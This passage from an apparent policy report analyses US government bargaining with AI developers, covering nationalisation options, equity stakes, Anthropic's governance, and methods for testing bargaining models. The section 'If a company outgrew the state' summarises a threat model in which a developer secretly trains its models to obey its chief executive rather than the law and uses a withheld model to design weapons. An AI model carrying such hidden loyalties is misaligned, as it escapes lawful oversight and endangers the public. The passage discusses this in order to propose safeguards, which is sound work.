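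| Research and information | Classified research, state ownership of inventions | Two developers withheld cryptographic findings without an order |
| Cybersecurity | Required practices, outside audits | Secure storage during reviews. Companies promised audits |
| Containment | Isolated testing, a government off switch | No rule, though the June order had a similar effect |
| Shareholding | Minority stake, veto share, full purchase | Talks about a stake in OpenAI |
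| Profits and tax | Windfall tax, capped returns | Proposals only. Chipmakers share revenue from some exports |

The government has imposed binding measures on developers or their suppliers in two groups, customers and computing, although the chip controls began in 2022, before the forecast. In five others (oversight, joint projects, staff access, research secrecy and cybersecurity), it has obtained something by agreement. In the remaining six, it has done little or nothing, or acted in the opposite direction.

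The forecast was right that national security would drive the process and, so far, that the government would stop short of ownership. But government control did not grow steadily. The administration lifted the June order within weeks and relaxed some chip controls while tightening control over releases. It also fought a developer's limits on military uses, whereas in the forecast the government was the one imposing limits.

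A list this long was bound to contain some correct predictions. Readers objected that the post counted ordinary contracts and monitoring as nationalisation, although many industries have both, and one of the post's writers largely agreed. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* similarly warns that the word "nationalization" can obscure as much as it clarifies. A more demanding forecast would specify which group will next contain a binding rule, and by what date. Board seats or compulsory security clearances would be the clearest signs of movement towards state control, since governments rarely impose either on ordinary companies.

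### Government shares in developers

The Trump administration has invested in nearly a dozen companies, by the Miami Herald's count. In August 2025 the government took a 9.9% stake in the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, without a seat on the board. By July 2026 Intel's shares had risen nearly 400%, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). That would make the stake worth more than $40 billion, though other chipmakers' shares had also risen sharply.

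Altman first suggested a government stake in OpenAI to the administration in 2025, according to Engadget's *The Trump administration is reportedly in talks about taking a stake*. OpenAI would donate the shares to a fund that might pay returns to American households. By July the company was reportedly discussing 5% and hoped other developers would give as much. Trump said "I might" when asked about stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic in an interview around the start of October, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. A source had said in July that Anthropic had not held such talks. The government bought its Intel stake under a law about chip subsidies, so a stake in an AI developer would probably need a new act of Congress.

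A company might give away shares because it expects something back. If giving away 5% of the shares raised the value of the whole company by about 5.3%, the remaining owners would lose nothing. Sebastian Mallaby argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* that investors would see the stake as a sign that the government was on Altman's side and would send contracts to OpenAI. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the stake looked like a "political move".

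The main objection is that a shareholder may be a lenient regulator. scenarica's *The Shareholder's Brake* cites Nat Purser of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, who fears that officials would enforce safety rules less if doing so reduced the value of the government's investment. If the government held 5% of the shares, a delay that cost the company 40 would cost the government 2. That is a small loss, and the 21% federal tax on corporate profits already gives the government a larger interest in the company's success, at least once the company makes a profit.

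Shares could still influence officials more than taxes do, because everyone can see the price fall on the day a regulator acts. If millions of households held shares, voters might also object to regulation that lowered the price. A stake in one developer would also give the government a reason to favour that developer over its competitors, which a tax on all developers would not.

Senator Bernie Sanders wants far more, proposing a one-time 50% tax on leading AI companies, payable in stock, according to Axios' *Trump* (2026). David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, called it a "stupidity tax" and warned against nationalisation, as Ma (2026) reported in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*. The tax is attractive to the government because developers couldn't avoid a tax on value they had already created. For the same reason, it resembles hold-up,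 and investors might expect the government to repeat it.

The size of a government's stake in a company is a poor measure of its control. In 2025 the US government obtained a "golden share" in U.S. Steel, a special share with a veto over certain decisions, when it allowed a Japanese company to buy the steelmaker. A single share of this kind in an AI developer would give officials more say over the developer than the government's 9.9% stake in Intel gives them over Intel.

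### China's technology companies

China's government has controlled its technology companies much more tightly. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, criticised financial regulators in a speech. On November 3 regulators halted the stock-market listing of his payments company, Ant Group, two days before it was due to start trading. The listing would have raised about $34 billion, more than any other up to that time.

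A wider campaign followed. In April 2021 regulators fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion) for abusing its market position. That summer they opened an investigation into the ride-hailing company Didi days after it listed in New York, and the government banned for-profit tutoring in school subjects. Ma gave up control of Ant in January 2023, and regulators fined the company about $1 billion that July.

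Before the halt, investors had valued Ant at about $315 billion. In July 2023 Ant offered to buy back shares at a price that valued it at about $79 billion, a quarter as much. This does not mean that f was 0.25, because technology shares had fallen in many countries and some of Ant's lost value came from lending that regulators wanted to stop. Ant had arranged huge numbers of consumer loans but kept only about 2% of them on its own books, so banks carried most of the risk. The state may also have valued what remained of Ant, together with its new control, much more highly than shareholders did.

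The Chinese government rarely needed to own these companies. State-backed investors took stakes of 1% in subsidiaries of Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and gained a board seat at the ByteDance unit. In return for cooperation, Beijing helps companies with favourable policies and protection. Buchanan and Collins say this help has in the past included industrial secrets stolen from American businesses.

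The campaign damaged investors' confidence, and in February 2025 Xi Jinping held a public meeting with Ma and other entrepreneurs to restore it. The harm to China's AI is harder to establish. DeepSeek started in July 2023, the month of Ant's fine, and within two years its models had alarmed American investors. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, funded it through his hedge fund, so it didn't depend on the outside investors whom the campaign had frightened. Founders without a hedge fund may have given up, and there is no way to count the companies that never started.

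### The case against government control

Opponents of state control can argue that it would weaken competition and oversight, as well as harm shareholders. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI check each other's progress, and a customer who dislikes one can use another. If the government ran all three as a single project, a mistaken research decision would affect the whole country's AI, and there would be no domestic rival to reveal the mistake. Officials would also find it harder to punish unsafe conduct in a project they had approved themselves.

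The political danger may be greater. A government that owned the best models could use them to watch opponents or shape what citizens read, and a company could no longer refuse. DeepSeek's role in Chinese surveillance shows that this worry has a basis. American courts and elections offer more protection, but they work slowly.

In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026), Adam Thierer observes that major technological revolutions, especially in communications, eventually bring calls for central control in the name of safety, jobs or sharing wealth. That pattern is a good reason to demand specific evidence of danger, but it doesn't show that the danger is absent, since governments kept nuclear weapons under state control and few people regret it.

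Supporters of state control reply that executives answer to no electorate. Even Altman has written that elected representatives "must make the rules". But a government can make rules without owning the companies, so this argument supports regulation more than seizure. The case for state ownership is strongest if a model becomes too dangerous for any private party to hold, or if its owner becomes too powerful to regulate.

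### If a company outgrew the state

In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) asks whether the second of these could happen. If AI systems took over AI research and greatly accelerated it, today's short leads between developers would become much larger gaps in ability. If research ran ten times as fast, for example, a three-month lead would amount to 30 months of progress at today's pace.

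Ordinary institutions and rival models might then be unable to defend against the leading company's AI. The police and armed forces would have to buy protection from the company they needed protection against. If the company had secretly trained its models to obey its chief executive, the state would depend on agents loyal to that executive. The company might also withhold its best model and use it to design weapons.

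Cotra suggests requiring developers to sell any model they use internally, so that they couldn't keep a private advantage. They would also have to train models to obey the law instead of the company, with safeguards against anyone secretly changing this. An outside body would check that they followed both rules. Keeping several developers level with each other would help too, but Cotra warns that a close race leaves less time to make the models safe.

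All of this depends on research accelerating sharply while one company is ahead. Today, a developer needs chips, electricity and buildings that the government can cut off or occupy. A company would have to escape that dependence before officials noticed the danger.

Officials who expected a company to overpower the state might seize it first. Suppose f is 0.4, so that a seizure would give the government 30 this year and 40 next year, when K no longer applies. If the government waits, the developer could offer it at most the whole 100 this year. But if the company would then overpower the state next year, an outcome the government values at −50, waiting is worth no more than 50, while seizing is worth 70. The government would therefore take over a developer that it would normally leave alone. One of Cotra's readers thought that partial or full nationalisation was much more likely than a company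 overpowering the state. Cotra's two rules would make seizure less tempting if an outside body could verify that the developer followed them, because the developer's restraint would then be believable.

If the company got that far, the bargaining model's assumption that the government can enforce its decisions would fail. Licences, fines, contracts and seizures all work because the state can overcome resistance by force. Without that power, the government could not carry out a seizure at all, and both sides' outside options would depend on what the company allowed.

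## Divided players and how the models can be tested

In March 2026, the Pentagon's negotiator emailed Anthropic's chief executive that a deal was very close. The company received its supply-chain designation letter the same day. This is hard to explain if the government is a unitary actor with a single set of aims.

### Talks at two tables

In *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics*, the political scientist Robert Putnam (1988) described international talks as a game at two tables. Negotiators reach a tentative deal with each other, then each has to get it accepted at home. This may require a formal vote, or only the cooperation of people who could wreck the deal. A side's "win-set", in Putnam's term, is all the deals its own people would accept. The two sides can agree only where their win-sets overlap.

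In the starting example, a government and a developer divide 100 and would get 40 and 30 without a deal. Both would accept any share for the government between 40 and 70, and an even split of the surplus gives it 55. Suppose the developer's board would reject any deal that gave the company less than 50. The government's share must then be between 40 and 50. If the two sides split that range evenly, the developer gets 55 instead of 45, so its chief executive gains from having a difficult board. But if officials also need at least 60 to satisfy Congress, the two demands add up to 110 and the talks fail.

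President Carter used this kind of limit in the Panama Canal talks, warning Panama's leader that further American concessions would endanger Senate approval. The advantage is smaller if a limit works like an outside option in Rubinstein's model. Two equally patient sides would split the 100 evenly without a limit, so a board that insisted on 50 would change nothing, and one that insisted on 55 would get exactly 55.

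Disagreement among a side's supporters can also make a deal easier. Suppose a developer needs majority support from its staff for a military contract. Contract A bans surveillance but allows autonomous weapons, and contract B does the reverse. If 45% of the staff would accept only A, 45% only B and 10% either, both contracts have 55% support. If 90% would accept only A and 10% either, only A can pass. Putnam uses these percentages to show that a divided side may be more likely to reach a deal than a united one. The divided side doesn't necessarily get better terms, because the other side can press for whichever contract it prefers. A side gets better terms when its supporters would rather have no deal than a bad one.

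A negotiator may also promise something and then fail to get their own side to accept it, which Putnam calls involuntary defection. The Pentagon's email in March may be an example, since the president and the defense secretary had already announced the punishment. But a negotiator who never meant to keep a promise can also blame superiors, and outsiders struggle to tell the two cases apart.

Publicity tends to shrink the win-set, because it draws in people who lose little if the talks fail. Putnam thinks this happened to both sides over the Panama Canal. It could also have happened in February 2026, once Anthropic and the Pentagon were arguing in public. This explanation differs from the one based on precedent because it would apply even if the Pentagon had no other AI suppliers.

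Putnam cites a study of international crises by Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, who found that top decision-makers were divided in half of their cases. Knowing about the bargaining inside each government considerably improved their predictions.

### Veto players

George Tsebelis's *Veto Players* (2002) is about how hard it is to change a policy. A veto player is a person or body that must agree before the policy can change. Suppose federal AI rules are scored from 0 (no rules) to 100 (the strictest imaginable), and current law is at 40. Each player accepts any change that brings the law closer to the level it prefers.

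| Player | Preferred level | Levels it would accept |
|---|---|---|
| House | 70 | 40 to 100 |
| President | 50 | 40 to 60 |
| Deciding senators | 45 | 40 to 50 |

The law can move only between 40 and 50. Adding a player who prefers 60 would make no difference, because that player would accept anything from 40 to 80, but adding one who prefers 35 would block every change. The distance between players therefore matters as much as their number.

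American officials need very different numbers of people to agree, depending on which power they use. A federal law on AI needs approval from the House, usually 60 senators, and the president. The June export order needed approval only from the executive branch, which helps explain how a government that had failed to pass an AI law could shut down two models in an evening. Courts can overturn such an order afterwards, but the process is slow.

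A president can reverse an order as easily as issue it, and can just as easily break a promise to leave developers alone. A developer that wants a lasting promise should prefer one that can be broken only if several veto players agree. With Democrats about to control Congress under a Republican president, Tsebelis's theory predicts few major AI laws in 2027 and continued reliance on executive powers. A major federal AI law that year would count against this prediction.

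States cannot veto a deal between a developer and a federal agency, but they can impose their own rules, so no agency can promise a developer that satisfying it will satisfy the rest of government. Agencies also want different things. The National Security Agency reportedly began using Anthropic's Mythos while its parent department was excluding Anthropic. Putnam describes negotiators finding silent allies among the other side's domestic groups, and a developer can likewise look for allies within government.

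### Who decides at Anthropic

Anthropic's filing of October 2026, which it made before selling shares to the public, shows how many people can influence a developer's decisions.

| Player | Formal power | Other influence |
|---|---|---|
| Seven co-founders | One share with 50.1% of the vote on most matters | Senior positions in the company |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | Public standing of its trustees |
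| Public shareholders | At most 49.9% of the vote on most matters | Can sell their shares |
| Partners such as Amazon and Google | No vote unless the law requires one | Supply computing and sell Claude |
| Other staff | Votes on a few issues | Can resign |

The founders hold their special share through a company in which each has one vote. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that if no majority of them agrees, the share's votes are divided in the same proportions as the public's. A deadlock among the founders would therefore give ordinary investors the deciding influence. The founders' share starts to expire once that company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days, and a 450-day transition follows, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic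 AI Incident*.

The trust is meant to protect Anthropic's public mission, and its trustees have no financial interest in the company. It chooses four of the seven directors, but one of the four also needs the consent of a board committee that the founders are expected to control, according to La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*. All seven founders, acting with a majority of voting shareholders, can dissolve the trust. In NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), the Harvard law professor Roberto Tallarita says that founders and employees could ally against the trustees in a dispute over whether to delay a model.

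It is less clear whether the trust could stop a particular deal with a government. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026) reports that it can block company decisions. The original design gave it advance notice of certain major board actions (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). But the agreement that governs the trust isn't public (loops, *Anthropic's corporate structure*, 2026), so a government negotiating with Anthropic may not know who has to approve a deal.

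This structure should make it easier for Anthropic to refuse a government's demands. Officials can threaten to reduce the company's value, but the investors who would lose money can't outvote the founders. Anthropic warns in the filing that it may make decisions that conflict with its financial interests, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, vowed on the day of the listing not to bend to "business or political pressure", quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

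The founders still face financial pressure. Each has a stake worth more than $20 billion, although they have pledged to give most of their shares away. The company has also committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, of which $69.8 billion falls due within a year, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). With bills that large, it may need investors again. Partners without votes also have influence, because cloud marketplaces run by companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft bring in about 48% of revenue.

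The founders' control also makes one of Putnam's tactics less convincing. A chief executive who says "my shareholders would never accept this" is bluffing if the founders can outvote the other shareholders. Amodei could more believably say this about the trust, especially if its trustees had already refused something.

Formal powers can also fail in a crisis. OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, but he returned as chief executive five days later after pressure from Microsoft, other investors and the staff, as Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* recounts. Two of the directors who had fired him resigned. The staff had no vote on the decision, but they owned valuable shares and could leave.

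Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion in equity, an average of about $44 million each. In Putnam's terms, people with that much to lose if negotiations fail should be more willing to accept a deal. But that wealth also means many can afford to resign on principle. After the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned over safety in September, Amodei responded with an essay calling for an industry-wide slowdown, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic’s IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026).

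The founders' special share did not exist during the February dispute with the Pentagon, so it cannot explain why Anthropic refused. But if the structure works as intended, future threats to Anthropic's market value should win fewer concessions than similar threats to a developer whose investors can replace its managers.

### Measuring power before the outcome

Anyone who knows who won a dispute can find reasons why the winner was strong. To avoid this, researchers should measure bargaining power using facts that predate the talks, and set the rules for doing so before they learn the outcome. Five indicators would cover most of the sources of power in these models.

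| Indicator | How to measure it | A high value favours |
|---|---|---|
| Government share of revenue | Direct sales, plus sales that a government ban would stop, as a share of all sales | Government |
| Close substitutes | Rival models of similar quality that already have the necessary approvals | Government |
| Time to switch supplier | Months the agency took over its last comparable change | Developer |
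| Assets that cannot move | Share of the developer's sites, equipment and fixed contracts tied to the country | Government |
| Cost of a month's delay | Developer's loss divided by the agency's, each as a share of what the deal is worth to it | Government |

How dependent a company appears to be on a government contract varies with the date of the revenue figure used. Anthropic's Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, about 1.1% of the company's annualised revenue at the end of 2025. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, and at that rate the agreement would be about 0.15% of annual revenue. A researcher who used the later figure to explain the February dispute would understate Anthropic's dependence by a factor of more than seven.

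The choice of market also matters, because Anthropic had at least two close rivals in February 2026 but none on the Pentagon's secret networks. Past switching times can also mislead. The Pentagon took 18 months to vet Anthropic, which suggested that replacing it would be slow, yet most of the classified work moved elsewhere in little more than six months.

### One case, coded and scored

Suppose a ministry and a developer are about to renew a contract and disagree about ten terms of similar importance. Two researchers separately score the indicators using facts dated the month before. They give an indicator +1 if it favours the ministry, −1 if it favours the developer, and 0 if it favours neither.

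| Indicator | +1 if | −1 if | Fact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government share of revenue | Above 10% | Below 2% | 1% | −1 |
| Close substitutes | Two or more | None | Two | +1 |
| Time to switch | Under 3 months | Over 12 months | 2 months | +1 |
| Assets that cannot move | Above 50% | Below 10% | 60% | +1 |
| Cost of delay, developer's relative to ministry's | Above 2 | Below 0.5 | About 1 | 0 |

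The total is +2. Under a rule the researchers wrote down in advance, a total of +2 or more means a 70% chance that the ministry will win at least six of the ten terms. Two other people, who haven't seen the scores, then compare the opening demands with the signed contract and find that the ministry won seven.

A standard way to score such a forecast is to square the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Here the score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If the ministry had won only four terms, it would have been 0.49. If the model's 70% forecasts come true 70% of the time, they average 0.21, only slightly better than the 0.25 that someone would get by always saying 50%.

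One correct prediction proves very little. Even tossing a coin would get at least eight out of ten predictions right about 5% of the time. The researchers should also score a rival forecast, such as one based only on opinion polls, on the same cases.

This method can overstate the power of a ministry that expects to lose, because the ministry may ask for less in its opening demands and win everything it asks for. Following the same relationships over time reduces the problem. Suppose a ministry wins four terms at first, then seven after a rival gains approval there. If a similar ministry with no new rival went from four to five over the same period, the rival's effect was probably closer to two terms than three.

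### What tests on multinationals found

Researchers tested bargaining models in this way long before there were AI developers. In *Bargaining Power of Multinationals and Host Governments* (1982), Nathan Fagre and Louis Wells studied American companies' subsidiaries in Latin America. They measured the outcome by the share of each subsidiary that the parent kept, since parents usually wanted full ownership and many host governments wanted local partners. Some companies liked having partners, so Fagre and Wells also accounted for how much a company owned where it was free to choose.

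They measured power separately, from features of the company and its industry. Companies tended to keep more ownership if they spent heavily on research or advertising, made many different products, or exported through their own affiliates. They kept less if several other multinationals competed in the same industry. That result is close to the prediction that a rival developer improves a government's terms.

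Stephen Kobrin's *Testing the Bargaining Hypothesis in the Manufacturing Sector in Developing Countries* (1987) covered 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 developing countries. Relative bargaining power again helped explain ownership, but Kobrin did not find the general decline in companies' terms that the obsolescing bargain predicts. Power could shift to the host country if the technology was mature and the subsidiary was not closely tied to the company's operations elsewhere, but companies kept or strengthened their position where technology kept changing. Frontier AI resembles the industries with changing technology, since a host government that learned to run last year's model would still want the next one.

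Ownership is an imperfect measure of who got their way. Donald Lecraw (1984) studied 153 subsidiaries in five South-East Asian countries and treated control over a subsidiary's decisions as separate from its ownership. The American "golden share" in U.S. Steel shows how the two can differ. In AI, better measures would be the number of days a release was delayed, the uses a contract allows and the staff time a developer promised.

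These studies also compare different companies at a single point in time, so their results could have other explanations. A company with valuable technology may stay out of countries that demand a local partner. It will then fully own all its subsidiaries, even if it never won a concession from a government.

By the 1990s many governments were competing for investors and no longer insisted on local partners. Ravi Ramamurti argued in 2001 that much of the bargaining had moved to a higher level, where rich countries and international lenders pressed developing countries to open their economies. Companies then negotiated within rules that governments had already agreed to. In the same year, Yadong Luo described relations between companies and host governments as increasingly cooperative.

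This criticism doesn't refute the models, because each side can still want a larger share of a deal that benefits both. But it does undermine ownership as a measure of bargaining power. If a government stops asking for local partners, the company keeps 100% whether it is strong or weak. Similarly, if the American government and an AI developer both want a new data centre, we can't tell from the lack of a dispute who would have won one.

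### What share prices could add

Anthropic's shares have traded since November 19, 2026, so researchers can begin to estimate how much investors think a government action will cost the company. They start with how the shares normally move with the market. Suppose Anthropic usually falls 1.5% when the market falls 1%. If the market falls 1% on the day officials announce a new restriction and Anthropic falls 5%, the unexplained fall is 3.5%, or $52.5 billion for a company worth $1.5 trillion.

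Such a figure could replace the guesses about punishment in the earlier examples. Rivals' share prices would help to interpret it. If a listed competitor's shares rose on the same day, investors probably expected customers to switch to it. If all AI companies' shares fell together, investors may have feared that the government would restrict the others next.

The eleven trading days up to December 4 are far too few to establish how the shares normally move. Other news can also arrive at the same time as the announcement of a restriction. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026) attributed the sharp swings in AI shares before the listing to worries about debt, a possible Democratic crackdown and the Nvidia chief's sudden departure. If investors already thought a restriction was 60% likely, announcing it would move the price by only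 40% of the restriction's full effect.

Share prices also measure only the company's loss, because a government has no shares. At Anthropic, they may not even reflect what the decision-makers care about, since the investors who set the price cannot outvote the founders.

### Why simulations are not tests

Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024), in *Trust AI Regulation?*, modelled large groups of users, developers and regulators who copy whichever strategy is doing better. Users decide whether to adopt AI, developers whether to make it safe, and regulators whether to enforce the rules. Let x be the share of users who adopt AI and y the share of developers who comply. Enforcing costs a regulator c, and punishing an unsafe developer costs a further v. A regulator's gain from enforcing instead of doing nothing is then

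−c − x(1 − y)v.

The gain from enforcing is always negative because a regulator in this version gets the same funding whether or not it does its job. Regulators therefore stop enforcing, however harsh the punishment is. If governments add a reward b for catching an unsafe developer, the gain becomes −c + x(1 − y)(b − v). When c and v are 0.5, everyone uses AI and half the developers comply, the gain is positive if b is above 1.5.

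That finding about the assumptions is useful because it gives researchers a reason to look at how real regulators are funded and rewarded. But running the simulation more times would give no evidence about whether the EU's AI Office gains anything from catching a developer.

In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) had language models play almost the same game. Copies of one model played the user, the developer and the regulator, without communicating, for one round or ten. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o and Mistral Large, both now well out of date. The results often differed from the theory and between the two models. When users could make their trust depend on the regulator's reputation, GPT-4o's single-round games moved towards trust, enforcement and safe products, while Mistral Large's produced little trust.

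The payoffs were the same, so the difference came from the models. Buscemi and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's choices may reflect what it learned in training about the EU's AI Act and the habits of real developers. If so, its answers partly reproduce the events that a bargaining model is supposed to explain. Asking it to play the Pentagon in February 2026 would have the same problem if accounts of the dispute were in its training data.

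Researchers could still use a language model in a real test by asking it to forecast negotiations that began after its training ended, recording its probabilities, and scoring them against the five indicators. The evidence would then come from the negotiations, with the language model as one more forecaster.

### Rival explanations

Ideology could explain some of the same events. An administration that distrusts a company's politics might punish it whatever the bargaining model predicts. This is consistent with the Pentagon accepting limits from OpenAI that resemble those it refused from Anthropic. It fits less well with events in April, when White House officials wanted to discuss Mythos with Anthropic, which they had recently shut out. If ideology were decisive, the terms would change with a new administration even if the alternatives stayed the same, and they would not change because a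 new rival appeared.

The Pentagon's negotiator has complained repeatedly about Anthropic's leaders, and the dispute may also have become personal. If personal conflict was the main cause, relations should improve soon after one of the people involved leaves. If the Pentagon was protecting its terms with other suppliers, a successor would probably keep the same clause. Segal reads the designation as an apparent attempt both to punish Anthropic and to intimidate other technology companies. Only the first motive requires personal or ideological hostility.

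The effect of law is harder to separate from that of bargaining power, because a legal right changes what each side gets if talks fail. But the two explanations predict different outcomes when a court decides on grounds unrelated to either side's strength. The split rulings on Anthropic's two designations, for example, depended largely on the wording of different laws. A good test would be a ruling that removes one of the government's powers while the number of rivals and the losses from delay stay the same. The next terms should then favour the developer, especially if the government had been threatening to use that power.

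Public opinion probably explains part of what happened in September. Coxon's resignation started a public argument about the speed of AI development, and by the end of the month the leading companies had signed a safety accord at the White House. The bargaining indicators had hardly changed during that time. A model of voluntary agreement under threat explains why the accord required so little, but it does not explain why the president and the companies wanted to be seen signing one.

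More than one of these explanations can be true. To compare them, a researcher has to choose cases where their predictions differ, instead of returning to the most famous dispute.

### Few cases, and mostly open disputes

Five American episodes in 2026 directly involved a leading developer: the Pentagon contract, the June order, the GPT-5.6 release, the September accord and the NSA's request about cryptography. Anthropic was involved in four, and the same president was in office throughout. Five indicators with three possible scores each give 243 combinations, so five related cases cannot show which indicator matters.

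Researchers could get more cases for testing the models by counting each contract renewal, model release and agency separately, and by including other countries. Cases involving the same company would still be related, so fifty contracts with Anthropic would provide much less information than fifty contracts with different suppliers.

Newspapers and courts also make some cases much more visible than others. Suppose a model correctly predicts the terms of 80 of 90 negotiations that end quietly, but only 3 of 10 that turn into open disputes. Its real success rate is 83%, but someone who studied only the disputes would put it at 30%. Bargaining theory gives a reason to expect such a gap, because the threats that work best never have to be carried out. Researchers can also make the opposite error by assuming that every quiet settlement proves there was a hidden threat.

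The remedy is to list the negotiations before finding out how they ended. Federal purchasing records include many contracts that nobody argued about in public, so a random sample of those records would capture some of the quiet settlements. Reviews of new models are harder to sample because the government has not published its framework for conducting them.
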